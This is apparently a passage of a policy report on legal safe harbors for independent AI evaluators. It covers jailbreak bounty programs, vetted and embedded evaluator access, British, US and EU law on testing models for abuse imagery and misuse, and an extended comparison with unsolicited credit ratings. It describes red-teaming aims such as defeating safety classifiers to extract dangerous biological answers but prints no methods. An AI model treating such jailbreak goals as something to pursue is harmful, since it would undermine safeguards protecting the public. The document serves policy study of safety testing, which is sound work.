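HackerOne named no AI developer as an adopter when it announced the framework, although it listed Anthropic among its customers. HackerOne's records suggest that Anthropic has not adopted it. The disclosure program that Anthropic closed to new reports on 7 May 2026 was marked as covered by HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research, but the field for the AI safe harbor was blank. Both fields are blank in the record for the bug bounty that Anthropic moved its reports to. A blank field does not prove that Anthropic refused, but Anthropic's claim to sole discretion is hard to reconcile with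 HackerOne's guidance that an organization should not be the only judge of good faith.

HackerOne offers the framework to its own customers, but OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd, a competitor. OpenAI could copy the wording without becoming a HackerOne customer, but there is no sign that it has. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment and got no reply before publication.

HackerOne has a commercial interest in reducing legal uncertainty. It sells bounty programs for AI security and safety (HackerOne, *AI Bug Bounty*), and the uncertainty discourages both its customers and the researchers who work through its platform. HackerOne and researchers both benefit from clear permission to test, so their interests mostly coincide. They might diverge if an adopter broke its promise, because HackerOne would have to choose between defending a researcher and keeping a paying customer. The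 company has made its older safe harbor the default for new programs but requires customers to opt in to the AI one. Making both the default would probably increase adoption more than another announcement would.

### Bounties for jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties but pay selected people to find certain kinds. Anthropic took applications for an invitation-only program in summer 2024, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The Future of Life Institute reports that in May 2025 Anthropic was offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.

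Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (16 March 2026) raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and accepts applications continuously. Participants try to defeat Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop Claude from giving dangerous help. Anthropic gives them a set of harmful biological questions and pays for a method that gets detailed answers to many of them.

Participants in this program avoid several problems that uninvited testers face. They have permission to attack the safeguards and free access to a version of the model with the same filters as Anthropic's most advanced public model. They also know which questions Anthropic considers dangerous, so they don't have to define success themselves.

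Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak-testing program sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed it, or publish details of the filters or models they tested. Anthropic, however, may indefinitely use, share and publish the data they submit.

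A researcher who wants to write about Claude's safeguards has reason to think carefully before applying, because she may have to leave any weakness she finds as a participant out of her paper. If she uses an ordinary account instead, she hasn't promised to withhold what she finds, but she lacks permission to look for weaknesses. Anthropic could improve her options by letting participants publish after a fixed period, perhaps with the working prompts removed.

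The program is also narrow and will not pay for research into whether Claude encourages delusions, discriminates between job applicants or gives bad medical advice. OpenAI similarly runs private bounty campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and invites researchers to apply when one opens.

### Researcher programs and vetted access

OpenAI also selects outside experts for a red teaming network. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI commissions the work, can choose which members do it, and may use some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. A specialist might find a serious flaw in that time but could hardly carry out a long study of her own design.

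Researcher access programs usually let researchers decide more of the design themselves. In early 2024 OpenAI had such a program and Anthropic had a limited one. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved their chances of admission, but also suggest that companies may simply have lacked the staff to review so many applications. Their evidence came from informal discussions, so it does not establish that OpenAI favored people its employees knew. Published admission criteria and a deadline for decisions would make the suspicion easier to test.

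The main advantage of a developer's invitation is deeper access to the model. An ordinary user sees only the answer, while researchers may want the probabilities behind each word, a copy of the model that stays fixed during the study, or versions from before and after safety training. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. An uninvited tester can count the refusals, but she cannot easily tell whether safety training caused them or the original model would have refused anyway. With access to both versions, she could ask each the same questions.

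Anthropic's verification programs give vetted users access to restricted capabilities by adjusting Claude's safeguards. An evaluator admitted to one of these programs could measure how well Claude performs a dangerous task when it is less likely to refuse, but she needs an ordinary account to measure how well the normal safeguards protect the public. Both measurements are useful, and a developer that offers only vetted access has not provided for the second.

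### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models, internal test results and the reasons for dismissing a warning, none of which customers can see. They might also notice if a developer ran ten safety tests and published only the eight that went well, while an outsider would have no way of knowing about the other two.

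Embedded evaluators still depend on the company they assess to let them in, give them the right records and answer their questions. Developers could reduce this dependence by letting an independent body choose the evaluators and by guaranteeing access for a fixed term, which would make it harder to remove a critical evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues report early disputes over publication, which suggest that evaluators' freedom to publish is not yet secure either.

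The pledges are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge how well they work. Even if they work well, a few people inside two companies cannot test every language, profession and kind of user. A nurse might notice that a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a children's medicine, an error that an embedded evaluator may never think to check for. She needs permission to investigate it properly, and she is unlikely to be offered an embedded position at Anthropic.

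### Why developers keep limits

OpenAI says it excludes ordinary jailbreaks from its main bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is a good reason not to pay for each one, since a person who found a successful role-play could submit dozens of variations, and fixing the underlying weakness might require months of research. It does not justify denying researchers legal protection. OpenAI itself treats payment and legal protection as separate decisions, offering safe harbor for research that it will not reward.

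Developers also worry about misuse. Anthropic says the consequences of jailbreaks could become more significant as models grow more capable. This risk justifies keeping a working method for getting biological weapons advice secret, perhaps even after a fix, but not permanently banning publication of anything about a flaw, including how often the filters failed.

A competitor can also copy a model by sending it many prompts and training its own system on the answers, and a large benchmark produces similar traffic. Researchers with deeper access might also leak trade secrets. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a tension between admitting more researchers and ensuring they all follow the disclosure rules. These concerns support limiting the volume of queries, restricting the reuse of answers and carefully vetting anyone who will see a model's internals. They have little bearing on whether a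 developer should promise not to sue a graduate student over 300 jailbreak prompts, because the answers would give a competitor almost nothing to train on.

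## Protection by statute and public policy

A developer can promise not to sue a researcher, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from charging her or a person shown in a fake image from suing her. The promise also does not cover researchers who test another company's model. Governments could protect researchers in these cases, but most of their measures on AI testing so far protect people whom a minister or a developer has chosen.

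### Where a developer's permission is no help

A developer's permission can protect a researcher under anti-hacking law, but it is not a defense to many other crimes. If a country bans making a certain kind of image, a researcher who makes one with the developer's permission has still broken the law.

A developer also cannot waive other people's claims against a researcher. If a researcher tests whether an image generator will produce a nude image of a well-known actress, and it does, she may have a claim against the researcher, particularly if the image leaks.

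Some developers promise researchers no protection. A researcher comparing models from ten developers might find that one developer protects her whole study, three protect only the search for security flaws, and six have no policy. She would have to drop some models or accept the risk.

### Testing image models for child abuse material

Criminal law is the greatest obstacle to testing for child sexual abuse material. A researcher could test an image generator by prompting it for this material and counting the refusals. But if the safeguards fail even once, she has made an illegal image, and her record of the failure is evidence against her.

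Creating or possessing such images, including those made with AI, is already a crime in Britain, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The Home Office wrote in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law blocked companies from testing for this material or exposed them to significant legal risk. As a result, they could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government telling the House of Lords that public safety organizations faced the same "significant legal jeopardy". A developer's consent therefore does little to reduce an evaluator's legal risk.

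The Protection of Children Act 1978 contains a defense for a person who needed to make an indecent image of a child to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The defense might cover a researcher who measures how often a commercial product generates such images, but few universities would let her risk prosecution to test it. US federal law also criminalizes this material and has no general exception for people who test AI models.

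Testers can check separately whether a model will produce adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. This gives some idea of the danger without creating anything illegal, but it does not show whether the filters would stop a direct request.

### The British scheme for authorized testers

In November 2025 the British government proposed to let ministers authorize testers. Candidates included AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove abuse images from the internet (UK government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024, although the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560.

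Parliament adopted the plan in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026. Ministers may make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to listed offenses, including making or possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating fake intimate images of adults. The defense can cover tests of whether a technology can produce such material, and investigations into whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose.

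The regulations may set conditions and fees, and may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations but not each authorization, which the UK government memorandum describes as essentially a contractual or regulatory matter. The Home Office wanted to change the testers and the technical conditions quickly. That flexibility is reasonable for the conditions, but it also lets a minister choose the testers with little outside scrutiny.

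The power to make regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have used it yet. Until they do, nobody has the new defense, and someone in Britain who tests an image model for abuse material faces the same criminal risk as before.

The risk may grow if other parts of the Act take effect first. One makes it an offense to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government says this offense is aimed at offenders who optimize models for this purpose and will not criminalize AI developers, but a researcher who downloaded such a tool to study it might need one of the Act's defenses. Another part extends the ban on possessing guides to child abuse to cover guides to creating the images. A precise record of prompts that got past a filter might count as a guide, though the researcher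 could argue that she had a legitimate reason to keep it. Neither change was in force in late August 2026, and an authorization could cover both offenses.

A minister could in principle authorize the IWF to test a model whose developer objects, since the Act does not require the developer's consent. But the listed offenses do not include those in Britain's anti-hacking law, and the scheme does not affect contracts or accounts, so the developer could still ban the IWF. The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025) reported that the NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted the law to make this testing compulsory. Compulsory testing would cover companies that would rather not look for the problem, but it would not by itself let outsiders check their results.

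British law treats research on terrorism differently. Collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offense, but the Terrorism Act lists academic research and journalism among the reasonable excuses. A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb could raise that excuse at trial without first applying to a minister. This approach is more open to freelancers but gives them less certainty, because they learn whether they qualify only after being charged. Advance authorization seems better for child abuse images. Many depict real children, so as few people as possible should be making them, and offenders would readily call themselves researchers.

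### Proposals in the United States

American proposals mostly concern research that produces lawful material. The simplest would extend the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers to cover tests for bias, false information and other faults that are not security flaws. After the Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI research in 2024, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne was still asking the department for guidance in January 2026. Extending the policy is probably the quickest option because it does not need Congress, but the extension would be as easy to withdraw as the existing policy.

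Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked Congress for two changes in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. The first was to extend the safe harbor in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in which three senators had included a version of the Knight First Amendment Institute's proposal. That safe harbor would have protected research on social media platforms, but probably not on services such as OpenAI's API. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

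Adding AI companies to the bill might not have been enough to protect jailbreaking, because the Institute's safe harbor covered collecting information, while a jailbreaker gets a model to generate something new. Congress would have had to describe that activity as well.

Congress had ordered the Defense Department to create a bug bounty for the AI models it was building into its operations. The second change in the memo's draft text would have extended the bounty to cover "unsafe model behaviors" as well as security vulnerabilities, rewarding people for finding a much wider range of flaws. But they would have been testing at the government's invitation, on models the department had chosen.

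The Hacking Policy Council wanted to protect the sharing of results as well as the testing. A 2015 federal law broadly protects organizations from liability when they share information for cybersecurity purposes, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. A bank that warned other banks about a racially biased model might not be covered, because bias is not a security threat. The Center saw the law's renewal, then due by September 2025, as a chance to address such gaps. It also recommended promoting bounties for finding bias and urged researchers to press federal and state legislators for protection from liability.

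It is unclear whether any state has acted on that request. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects certain employees who report serious dangers at their own companies, but not outsiders with ordinary accounts.

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union offers stronger protection to evaluators whom developers accept. In July 2025 the European Commission published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign the chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to these models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria they use to assess applicants.

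Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger the public, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

These terms come close to combining the two safe harbors from the 2024 proposal, with a shorter wait before publication. They also give evaluators much more freedom to publish than Anthropic's jailbreak bounty does.

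However, the promise appears to cover only evaluators who receive access under the code. A signatory could therefore keep its promise and still suspend a researcher who opened an ordinary account without applying for this access. A developer may also refuse to provide the access if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU to evaluate the model and reduce those risks. But a company can meet these duties without signing the code, and a company that hasn't signed has not made the code's promise about retaliation.

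Klyman and colleagues point to the EU's protection of social media research as a precedent for AI. The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from online platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly EU users and that the Commission has designated as very large. A standalone chatbot is not automatically covered, though the Commission could designate one that works as a search engine. Researchers may also be able to study chatbot replies posted publicly on a designated platform, such as Grok's on X. In either case, the Act gives them access to data but does not authorize them to jailbreak the model.

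### Anti-hacking laws in Britain and Europe

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorized access to programs or data on a computer, and it has no defense for research in the public interest. In 2025 the security minister said the government was considering a defense that would protect researchers from prosecution "as long as they meet certain safeguards", according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). The campaign, which has long called for such a defense, welcomed the announcement as a major breakthrough. The announcement itself gives researchers no legal protection, however, and it is unclear whether a bill has followed. It was also about security researchers, so the defense might not cover a study of a chatbot's medical advice.

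Belgium and Portugal have already changed their laws to protect people who look for security vulnerabilities. Since 2023, Belgium has allowed people to do this without the system owner's consent if they mean no harm, do no more than necessary, and report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They need the center's agreement before they publish. In December 2025, Portugal added an exemption for people who look for vulnerabilities in order to improve security. They must report what they find promptly, may not profit beyond their normal pay, and may not disrupt systems or use methods such as phishing.

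Both laws protect security testing even when the company has not agreed to it. An AI evaluator would still have to persuade a court that a jailbreak is a vulnerability, and would probably fail to persuade it that political bias is one. Belgium's publication rule would also be a serious drawback for journalists, because a government body would decide when they could publish.

### Audits required by law

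Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028. A law like this requires the developer to admit an appointed evaluator but gives nobody else a right to test. Financial audits work in much the same way. The auditor can inspect a company's books, but a journalist who suspects fraud has no right to see them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that draw on training processes, internal records and staff interviews, and sorts them into four levels by how much confidence they justify. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Tests from ordinary accounts are therefore still a useful check.

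The proposal also recommends safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. The safe harbors are meant to avoid a "liability gap", presumably one in which a careless auditor could harm someone without having to compensate them.

Laws that require audits could also protect outside evaluators, for instance by forbidding developers to penalize anyone who reports a flaw to the auditor. Without such protection, a developer might cite its audit as a reason to refuse other testing.

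### Whether to legislate

A statute would apply even to developers that have not promised to protect researchers. According to a 2024 memo by Klyman and colleagues, several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them, and many legal teams did not want to take a risk that no law required. The memo does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check this, but it fits the fact that no developer is yet known to have promised to keep researchers' accounts open.

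Legislation would protect researchers more securely than a developer's voluntary promise, which the developer could withdraw after an unfavorable report. Congress could void contract terms that forbid good-faith testing, as it did with terms that forbid customer reviews. It could also protect researchers from prosecution and from some third-party claims, and courts would decide who qualified.

Supporters of voluntary protection can reply that developers have closed researchers' accounts but there is little sign of them suing, so a statute might address a rare problem. A statute would also be slow to change. A definition of good faith written with chatbots in mind might suit AI agents badly, whereas a developer can revise its own policy quickly. A narrow law could also imply that research outside its terms was illegal, as Perlmutter feared a copyright exemption would. Legislators may also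 prefer a list of approved testers, as in Britain, which would be unlikely to include a freelance artist.

The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss, because a less capable attacker might need a published jailbreak even though a well-funded intelligence agency may not. The 2024 memo therefore overstates its case when it claims that safety testing adds no safety risks because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway.

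As with the voluntary safe harbors, the risk of misuse is a stronger objection to protecting researchers' accounts than to limiting lawsuits against researchers. A statute could therefore bar civil claims over good-faith testing and provide a defense to anti-hacking charges for the same testing. It could let developers cut off a dangerous conversation immediately but require them to give a reason for suspending a researcher and to hear the researcher's appeal promptly.

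## What credit rating experience suggests about protecting unwelcome evaluators

Credit rating agencies have long rated borrowers that did not ask to be rated, and American courts and regulators have spent decades deciding how far to allow it. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, usually given as a grade such as Aaa or B2. An issuer is a company or public body that borrows by selling bonds, and a poor rating generally means it pays a higher interest rate. Most issuers request and pay for their ratings. A rating the issuer did not request is called unsolicited. Estimates of how common these are vary widely. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2012) gives figures from about 10% of S&P's ratings between 2004 and 2011 to 53% of the issuers in an earlier international sample.

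### What lets agencies rate borrowers who did not ask

To rate an issuer uninvited, an agency needs information about it, the freedom to publish an opinion, and an income from someone else.

Much of the information behind an unsolicited rating comes from filings that securities law requires. Since the 1930s, US companies that sell shares or bonds to the public have had to publish audited accounts and describe their finances, and anyone can now download these filings from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. An issuer can refuse to meet an analyst or show her its forecasts, but it can't stop her from reading its accounts. School districts and cities are exempt from most of these filing rules, so their raters rely more on budgets and on the documents that accompany a bond sale. Moody's, one of the three largest agencies, says it publishes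 an unsolicited rating only if it has enough information, and that the issuer cannot decline publication. *Is Solicitation Status Related to Rating Conservatism and Rating Quality?* (Zhao, Moreira and Wang, 2021) quotes both statements.

Readers originally paid for credit ratings. *Who rates the raters?* describes John Moody's railroad-bond ratings, which subscribers received as an annual book from 1909. Moody's, S&P and Fitch now charge issuers, and those fees allow them to rate other issuers for free. Some smaller agencies still depended on investors long after that change. The New York Sun's *Who’s Rating the Rating Agencies?* reports that some 400 investment companies paid Egan-Jones between $8,000 and $28,000 a year, and that it took no fees from issuers. An issuer that dislikes an unsolicited rating has no fee to withhold, although the big agencies still have a reason to please issuers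 in general.

The freedom to publish depends on the First Amendment, and the leading case on unsolicited ratings began with a school district in Colorado.

### Jefferson County School District v. Moody's

In 1993 the Jefferson County School District decided to refinance part of its debt at lower interest rates by selling new bonds. It had hired Moody's in the past but chose two other agencies this time, so it paid Moody's nothing and gave it no current financial information. Judge Henry (1999), in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc*, gives the district's account of what happened next.

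The bonds went on sale on 20 October, and buyers soon ordered nearly all of them. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's published an article on its electronic news service. Moody's acknowledged that nobody had asked it to rate the bonds, but said it intended to do so after the sale. It called the outlook for the district's debt "negative" because of "ongoing financial pressures", which it attributed partly to the state's past underfunding of schools and a new constitutional amendment requiring voters to approve certain tax increases. Dow Jones repeated the negative outlook within minutes. The district alleged that orders then stopped, several buyers cancelled, and it had to offer a higher interest rate to complete the sale, at a net loss of $769,000.

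The district sued Moody's for publishing an injurious falsehood and for intentionally interfering with its contracts and prospective business. It later tried to add antitrust claims, alleging that Moody's had published the article to punish it for hiring competitors and had done the same to other issuers. Moody's, which had already rated the district's older bonds, said it owed their holders an analysis of the new ones (Education Week, 1996).

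The trial court dismissed the case, and in 1999 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and several nearby states, upheld the dismissal. Both courts assumed for the sake of argument that the district's allegations were true. There was no trial, so nobody established why Moody's published when it did.

The Tenth Circuit relied on *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, a 1990 Supreme Court decision. Under *Milkovich*, calling a statement an opinion does not automatically protect it, but the First Amendment fully protects an opinion on a matter of public concern if it implies no fact that someone could prove false. The district did not dispute the underfunding or the amendment. It argued that the words "due in part" hinted at other problems, and that readers would assume Moody's had up-to-date information. The court found this too vague. One analyst might stress the new tax limits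 and another rising property values, and they could disagree about the district's creditworthiness without either getting a fact wrong.

The district also argued that it was suing over Moody's conduct in choosing to publish negative ratings at damaging moments. The court answered that deciding when to speak is not conduct separate from speech, and that a hostile motive does not remove the protection for speech. It rejected the antitrust claims for a similar reason. The defendants in the cases the district cited had done more than speak. Engineers, for example, had refused to bid against one another, while Moody's had only published an article.

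### The limits of that protection

The judges declined to give raters complete immunity. They wrote that a phrase like "negative outlook" might lose its protection if Moody's combined it with specific factual assertions, and that an agency could not escape liability for materially false statements by using the word "opinion". They also cited a case in which another court had treated a broadcaster's remark that a product "didn't work" as a factual claim because someone could test it.

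This limit matters to AI evaluators because a careful evaluation consists largely of specific factual claims. "This chatbot is unsuitable for teenagers" resembles a credit opinion, but "it answered 140 of our 200 questions about suicide methods" is false if the tester miscounted. A developer that sued would probably have to prove the error. Henry also describes several cases in which courts protected critics who had disclosed the facts behind their conclusions, so evaluators have a legal as well as a scientific reason to publish their prompts, scoring rules and test dates. They may have to withhold any prompts that contain a working jailbreak, which would make their conclusions harder to defend.

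Later courts have disagreed about how far the protection extends. In *Compuware v. Moody's* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a software company unhappy with its rating had to show that Moody's had published it knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth, even on the company's claim for breach of contract. In 2009, a federal judge in New York refused to give the usual First Amendment protection to ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors. In 2014, a California appeals court let the state's public pension fund pursue a similar claim. Investors have also lost on other grounds, as in 2012, when the federal appeals court in New York affirmed the dismissal of a claim that Moody's and the parent company of S&P had negligently misrepresented the quality of certain securities. For an AI evaluator, the 2009 decision is a reason to publish openly and not just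 sell a confidential report to a few clients.

The largest payments concerned ratings that issuers had bought. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million to settle allegations about its ratings of mortgage-related securities before the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement*. Fortune (2017) reports that Moody's noted the settlement contained no finding that it had broken the law. Moody's was accused of misleading investors with ratings that were too generous, almost the reverse of the school district's complaint.

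Congress had meanwhile made agencies easier to sue. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied the securities laws' penalties to agencies' statements as it does to those of accounting firms and securities analysts, and removed a special protection for forward-looking statements. A suit for damages may now proceed if the investor alleges facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts its method relied on, or to verify them with an independent source. The Act also repealed an SEC rule that had shielded agencies from liability as experts when issuers quoted their ratings in registration documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings, and SEC staff allowed issuers of asset-backed securities to leave the ratings out.

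These changes mainly help investors who relied on a rating, and do little for a borrower who resents one. They could still be a poor model for AI. A duty to investigate thoroughly is reasonable for an agency that can read public financial statements, but unfair to an evaluator whose investigation the developer could end by closing her account.

### Pressure on issuers to pay

Agencies have also faced credible accusations of abusing unsolicited ratings. The U.S. *Senate Hearing 109-465* reprints a 2004 *Washington Post* investigation of Moody's dealings with Hannover Re, a large German insurer. In 1998 Moody's wrote that it would rate Hannover for free and looked forward to the day the company would pay. Hannover, which already paid two other agencies, declined to pay Moody's. Its finance chief at the time recalled a Moody's official saying that payment "could have a positive impact" on the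 rating.

Moody's first rating of Hannover was only one notch below S&P's. Over the next few years, Moody's lowered the rating repeatedly while continuing to offer Hannover its services. In March 2003 it cut Hannover's debt by three notches to junk status, and the company lost about $175 million in market value within hours. The two agencies Hannover paid had seen its confidential data and still rated it highly. Moody's had published reasons for concern, including Hannover's high leverage, and may have believed them. It may also have been honestly mistaken, since it had less information. But Hannover's managers could hardly ignore the sales pitch, which shows why even an honest bad rating can feel like a threat when the rater is also selling something.

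Other issuers complained too, including Northern Trust, a Chicago bank, which told the SEC that agencies had billed it for ratings it had not requested and that it had sometimes paid to preserve goodwill. In 1996 the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry that focused on unsolicited ratings and on whether Moody's had unfairly pressured bond issuers to hire it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probes Rating Tactics at Moody's*. The department closed the inquiry in 1999. According to the Department of Justice's *Moody's Investors Service Inc. Pleads Guilty to Obstruction of Justice* (2001), Moody's pleaded guilty two years later to obstructing the inquiry, because an employee had destroyed documents, and paid a $195,000 fine. The conviction did not establish that Moody's had coerced anyone.

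In 2007 the SEC adopted Rule 17g-6, which bars registered credit rating agencies from making a rating conditional on the purchase of their other services. It also bars them from departing from their own methods, or threatening to, because an issuer has or hasn't paid. The SEC reasoned in *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007) that borrowers depend on good ratings for cheap credit, which gives agencies leverage they could use to win business.

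The SEC had also proposed to forbid an agency from issuing an unsolicited rating and then trying to persuade the issuer to pay for it. Commenters objected that this would prohibit legitimate business, and the SEC left the ban out until it understood the practice better. The version of the rule on FindLaw, current to January 2025, still does not contain the ban. An agency can therefore send a letter like the one Hannover received, as long as it doesn't offer or threaten to change the rating.

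### Why unsolicited ratings tend to be lower

Van Roy (2013), in *Is There a Difference Between Solicited and Unsolicited Bank Ratings*, studied one sample of banks rated by Fitch and another rated by S&P, and found that unsolicited ratings tended to be lower even after allowing for observable differences between the banks. Agencies may be punishing issuers that don't request ratings. They may also be more cautious when they have only public information, an explanation Van Roy considers more likely for banks. Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010), in *Rating opaque borrowers*, found strong evidence of excessive caution only for banks. A third possibility is that weak issuers avoid requesting ratings. Zhao and colleagues favor this explanation because they found that Moody's unsolicited ratings were lower but no less accurate.

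Accurate unsolicited ratings would not completely clear the agencies of pressuring issuers to pay. In a mathematical model by Fulghieri and colleagues, an agency can charge more because issuers fear a bad unsolicited rating. Good issuers pay, so the agency never has to carry out the threat, and the unsolicited ratings that researchers can observe are low but fair.

### Raters and AI evaluators compared

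None of these courts, regulators or economists was writing about AI. The comparison below and the lessons that follow are inferences from their work.

| Condition | Unsolicited credit rater | Uninvited AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Mostly filings and other public documents | Answers from a model, usually on the developer's machines |
| Control over access | Issuer can withhold private information but not public filings | Developer can close the account |
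| Freedom to publish | Strong protection for opinions, less for false statements of fact | Similar protection for the report, but the terms may forbid the testing behind it |
| Income | Subscribers, or other issuers | Employers, grants or customers, sometimes with free credits from the developer |
| Rules against coercion | Rule 17g-6, for registered agencies | General law on extortion and fraud, but no equivalent rule |
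| Risk from publication | Investors may sell and borrowing may cost more | Attackers may copy a jailbreak |

The most important difference is that a developer can ban one evaluator and continue to serve everyone else, whereas a borrower cannot withdraw its public filings from one critic. If Jefferson County had kept all its financial records on a private website and cancelled Moody's login after the article appeared, the court's decision would have protected that article, but Moody's would have had little information for the next one.

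The contrast is not absolute. Borrowers can favor friendly agencies with private meetings and forecasts, as Hannover did with the agencies it paid, and a banned AI evaluator may still be able to study conversations that other users have chosen to share, although these seldom contain the questions she would have asked. Until she is banned, she has better evidence than a credit analyst in one respect, because she can observe the product directly, while the analyst depends on financial statements that the borrower prepared and may have falsified.

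The First Amendment does not solve this problem, because it limits what governments can do, including what damages a court can award for speech, but does not normally stop a private company from refusing a customer. A developer could also make a better argument about conduct than the school district did, by suing over 300 jailbreak prompts as a breach of contract without mentioning the report. Protecting speech alone would therefore leave an AI evaluator exposed to both the ban and a lawsuit over her methods.

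Securities regulation already compels access of this kind. Since 2010, when a bank packages loans into securities and hires an agency to rate them, Rule 17g-5 has generally required the bank to give other registered agencies the same information through a password-protected website. Those agencies must keep it confidential and use it only for ratings. The bank therefore cannot restrict the data to the agency it pays. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to offer other qualified evaluators whatever access it gives its chosen one. Because it would cover only qualified evaluators, as the securities rule covers only registered agencies, it would help established research groups more than freelancers.

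### Lessons for AI evaluation

The rating agencies' experience suggests, above all, that lawmakers should protect access as well as publication. For AI, the closest equivalent to a public filing is the product a developer already sells to everyone. A modest rule would let critics keep buying it at the normal price and under the normal limits, and would forbid the developer to ban them for what they published. Unlike reading a company's accounts, using a model uses the developer's computing power and may produce dangerous instructions, so the developer should still be able to charge for its service and act on dangerous prompts.

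The difficult case is a researcher who sent dangerous prompts and also published an embarrassing report, because the developer can always cite the prompts as its reason for suspending her. The SEC recognized that it could hardly prove why a rating agency had acted without seeing internal communications, so it required agencies to keep them for three years. A rule could likewise require a developer to record its reasons when it suspends an evaluator and show them to whoever hears her appeal. If the developer had ignored the same prompts for six months and acted the day after her report appeared, the record would show that.

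Evaluators should also not be allowed to charge the companies they test for keeping flaws secret. Offering to hide a serious flaw for a fee is close to blackmail, and protecting evaluators who do it would discredit the rest. Selling repairs is less clear-cut. Some of the people best able to find flaws earn their living by fixing them, and a complete ban on selling repairs might drive them out of uninvited testing. The SEC's abandoned proposal faced the same objection. A more sensible rule would forbid evaluators from soliciting work from a developer for perhaps a year after testing its systems uninvited, and would forbid any payment that depends on the result. Bug bounties could continue, because the developer offers the reward publicly before anyone has found the flaw.

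Selling to several developers would not make an evaluator independent either. The SEC prohibits a credit rating agency from issuing a rating at the request of a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. An evaluator funded equally by six AI developers would get about 17% of its revenue from each. To meet the SEC's standard, a commercial evaluator would need substantial income from other sources, such as businesses that buy AI services.

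Disclosing whether the developer cooperated would be easy and useful. After the mall owner Simon Property dropped Fitch in the late 1990s, Fitch rated it anyway and did not disclose that the company had not helped. A former agency official told *The Washington Post* that investors tend to assume a rater has had access to confidential information. A 2009 EU regulation requires agencies to state prominently whether the rated party took part in an unsolicited rating and whether the agency saw its internal documents. When S&P applied the rule in February 2011, it reclassified its ratings of 14 governments as unsolicited.

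An AI evaluator could similarly state whether she used an ordinary account, received free credits or had the safeguards adjusted for her. Readers could then judge what she might have missed. She could still test under a false name, because she would disclose these details only when she published.

Developers should also have a chance to reply. EU rules require an agency to show a rated organization its rating and the main reasons for it at least a full working day before publication, so that the organization can point out factual errors. An AI developer might notice that the evaluator had tested a discontinued version. The evaluator should finish her tests and save her records before asking for comment, because the developer could otherwise ban her or quietly change the model. The deadline for replying should be short, and the developer should not be able to veto publication. A US law forcing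 her to print the reply would probably be unconstitutional, since the Supreme Court struck down a similar law for newspapers in 1974. A legal safe harbor could instead make seeking comment a condition of protection.

### Where the analogy fails

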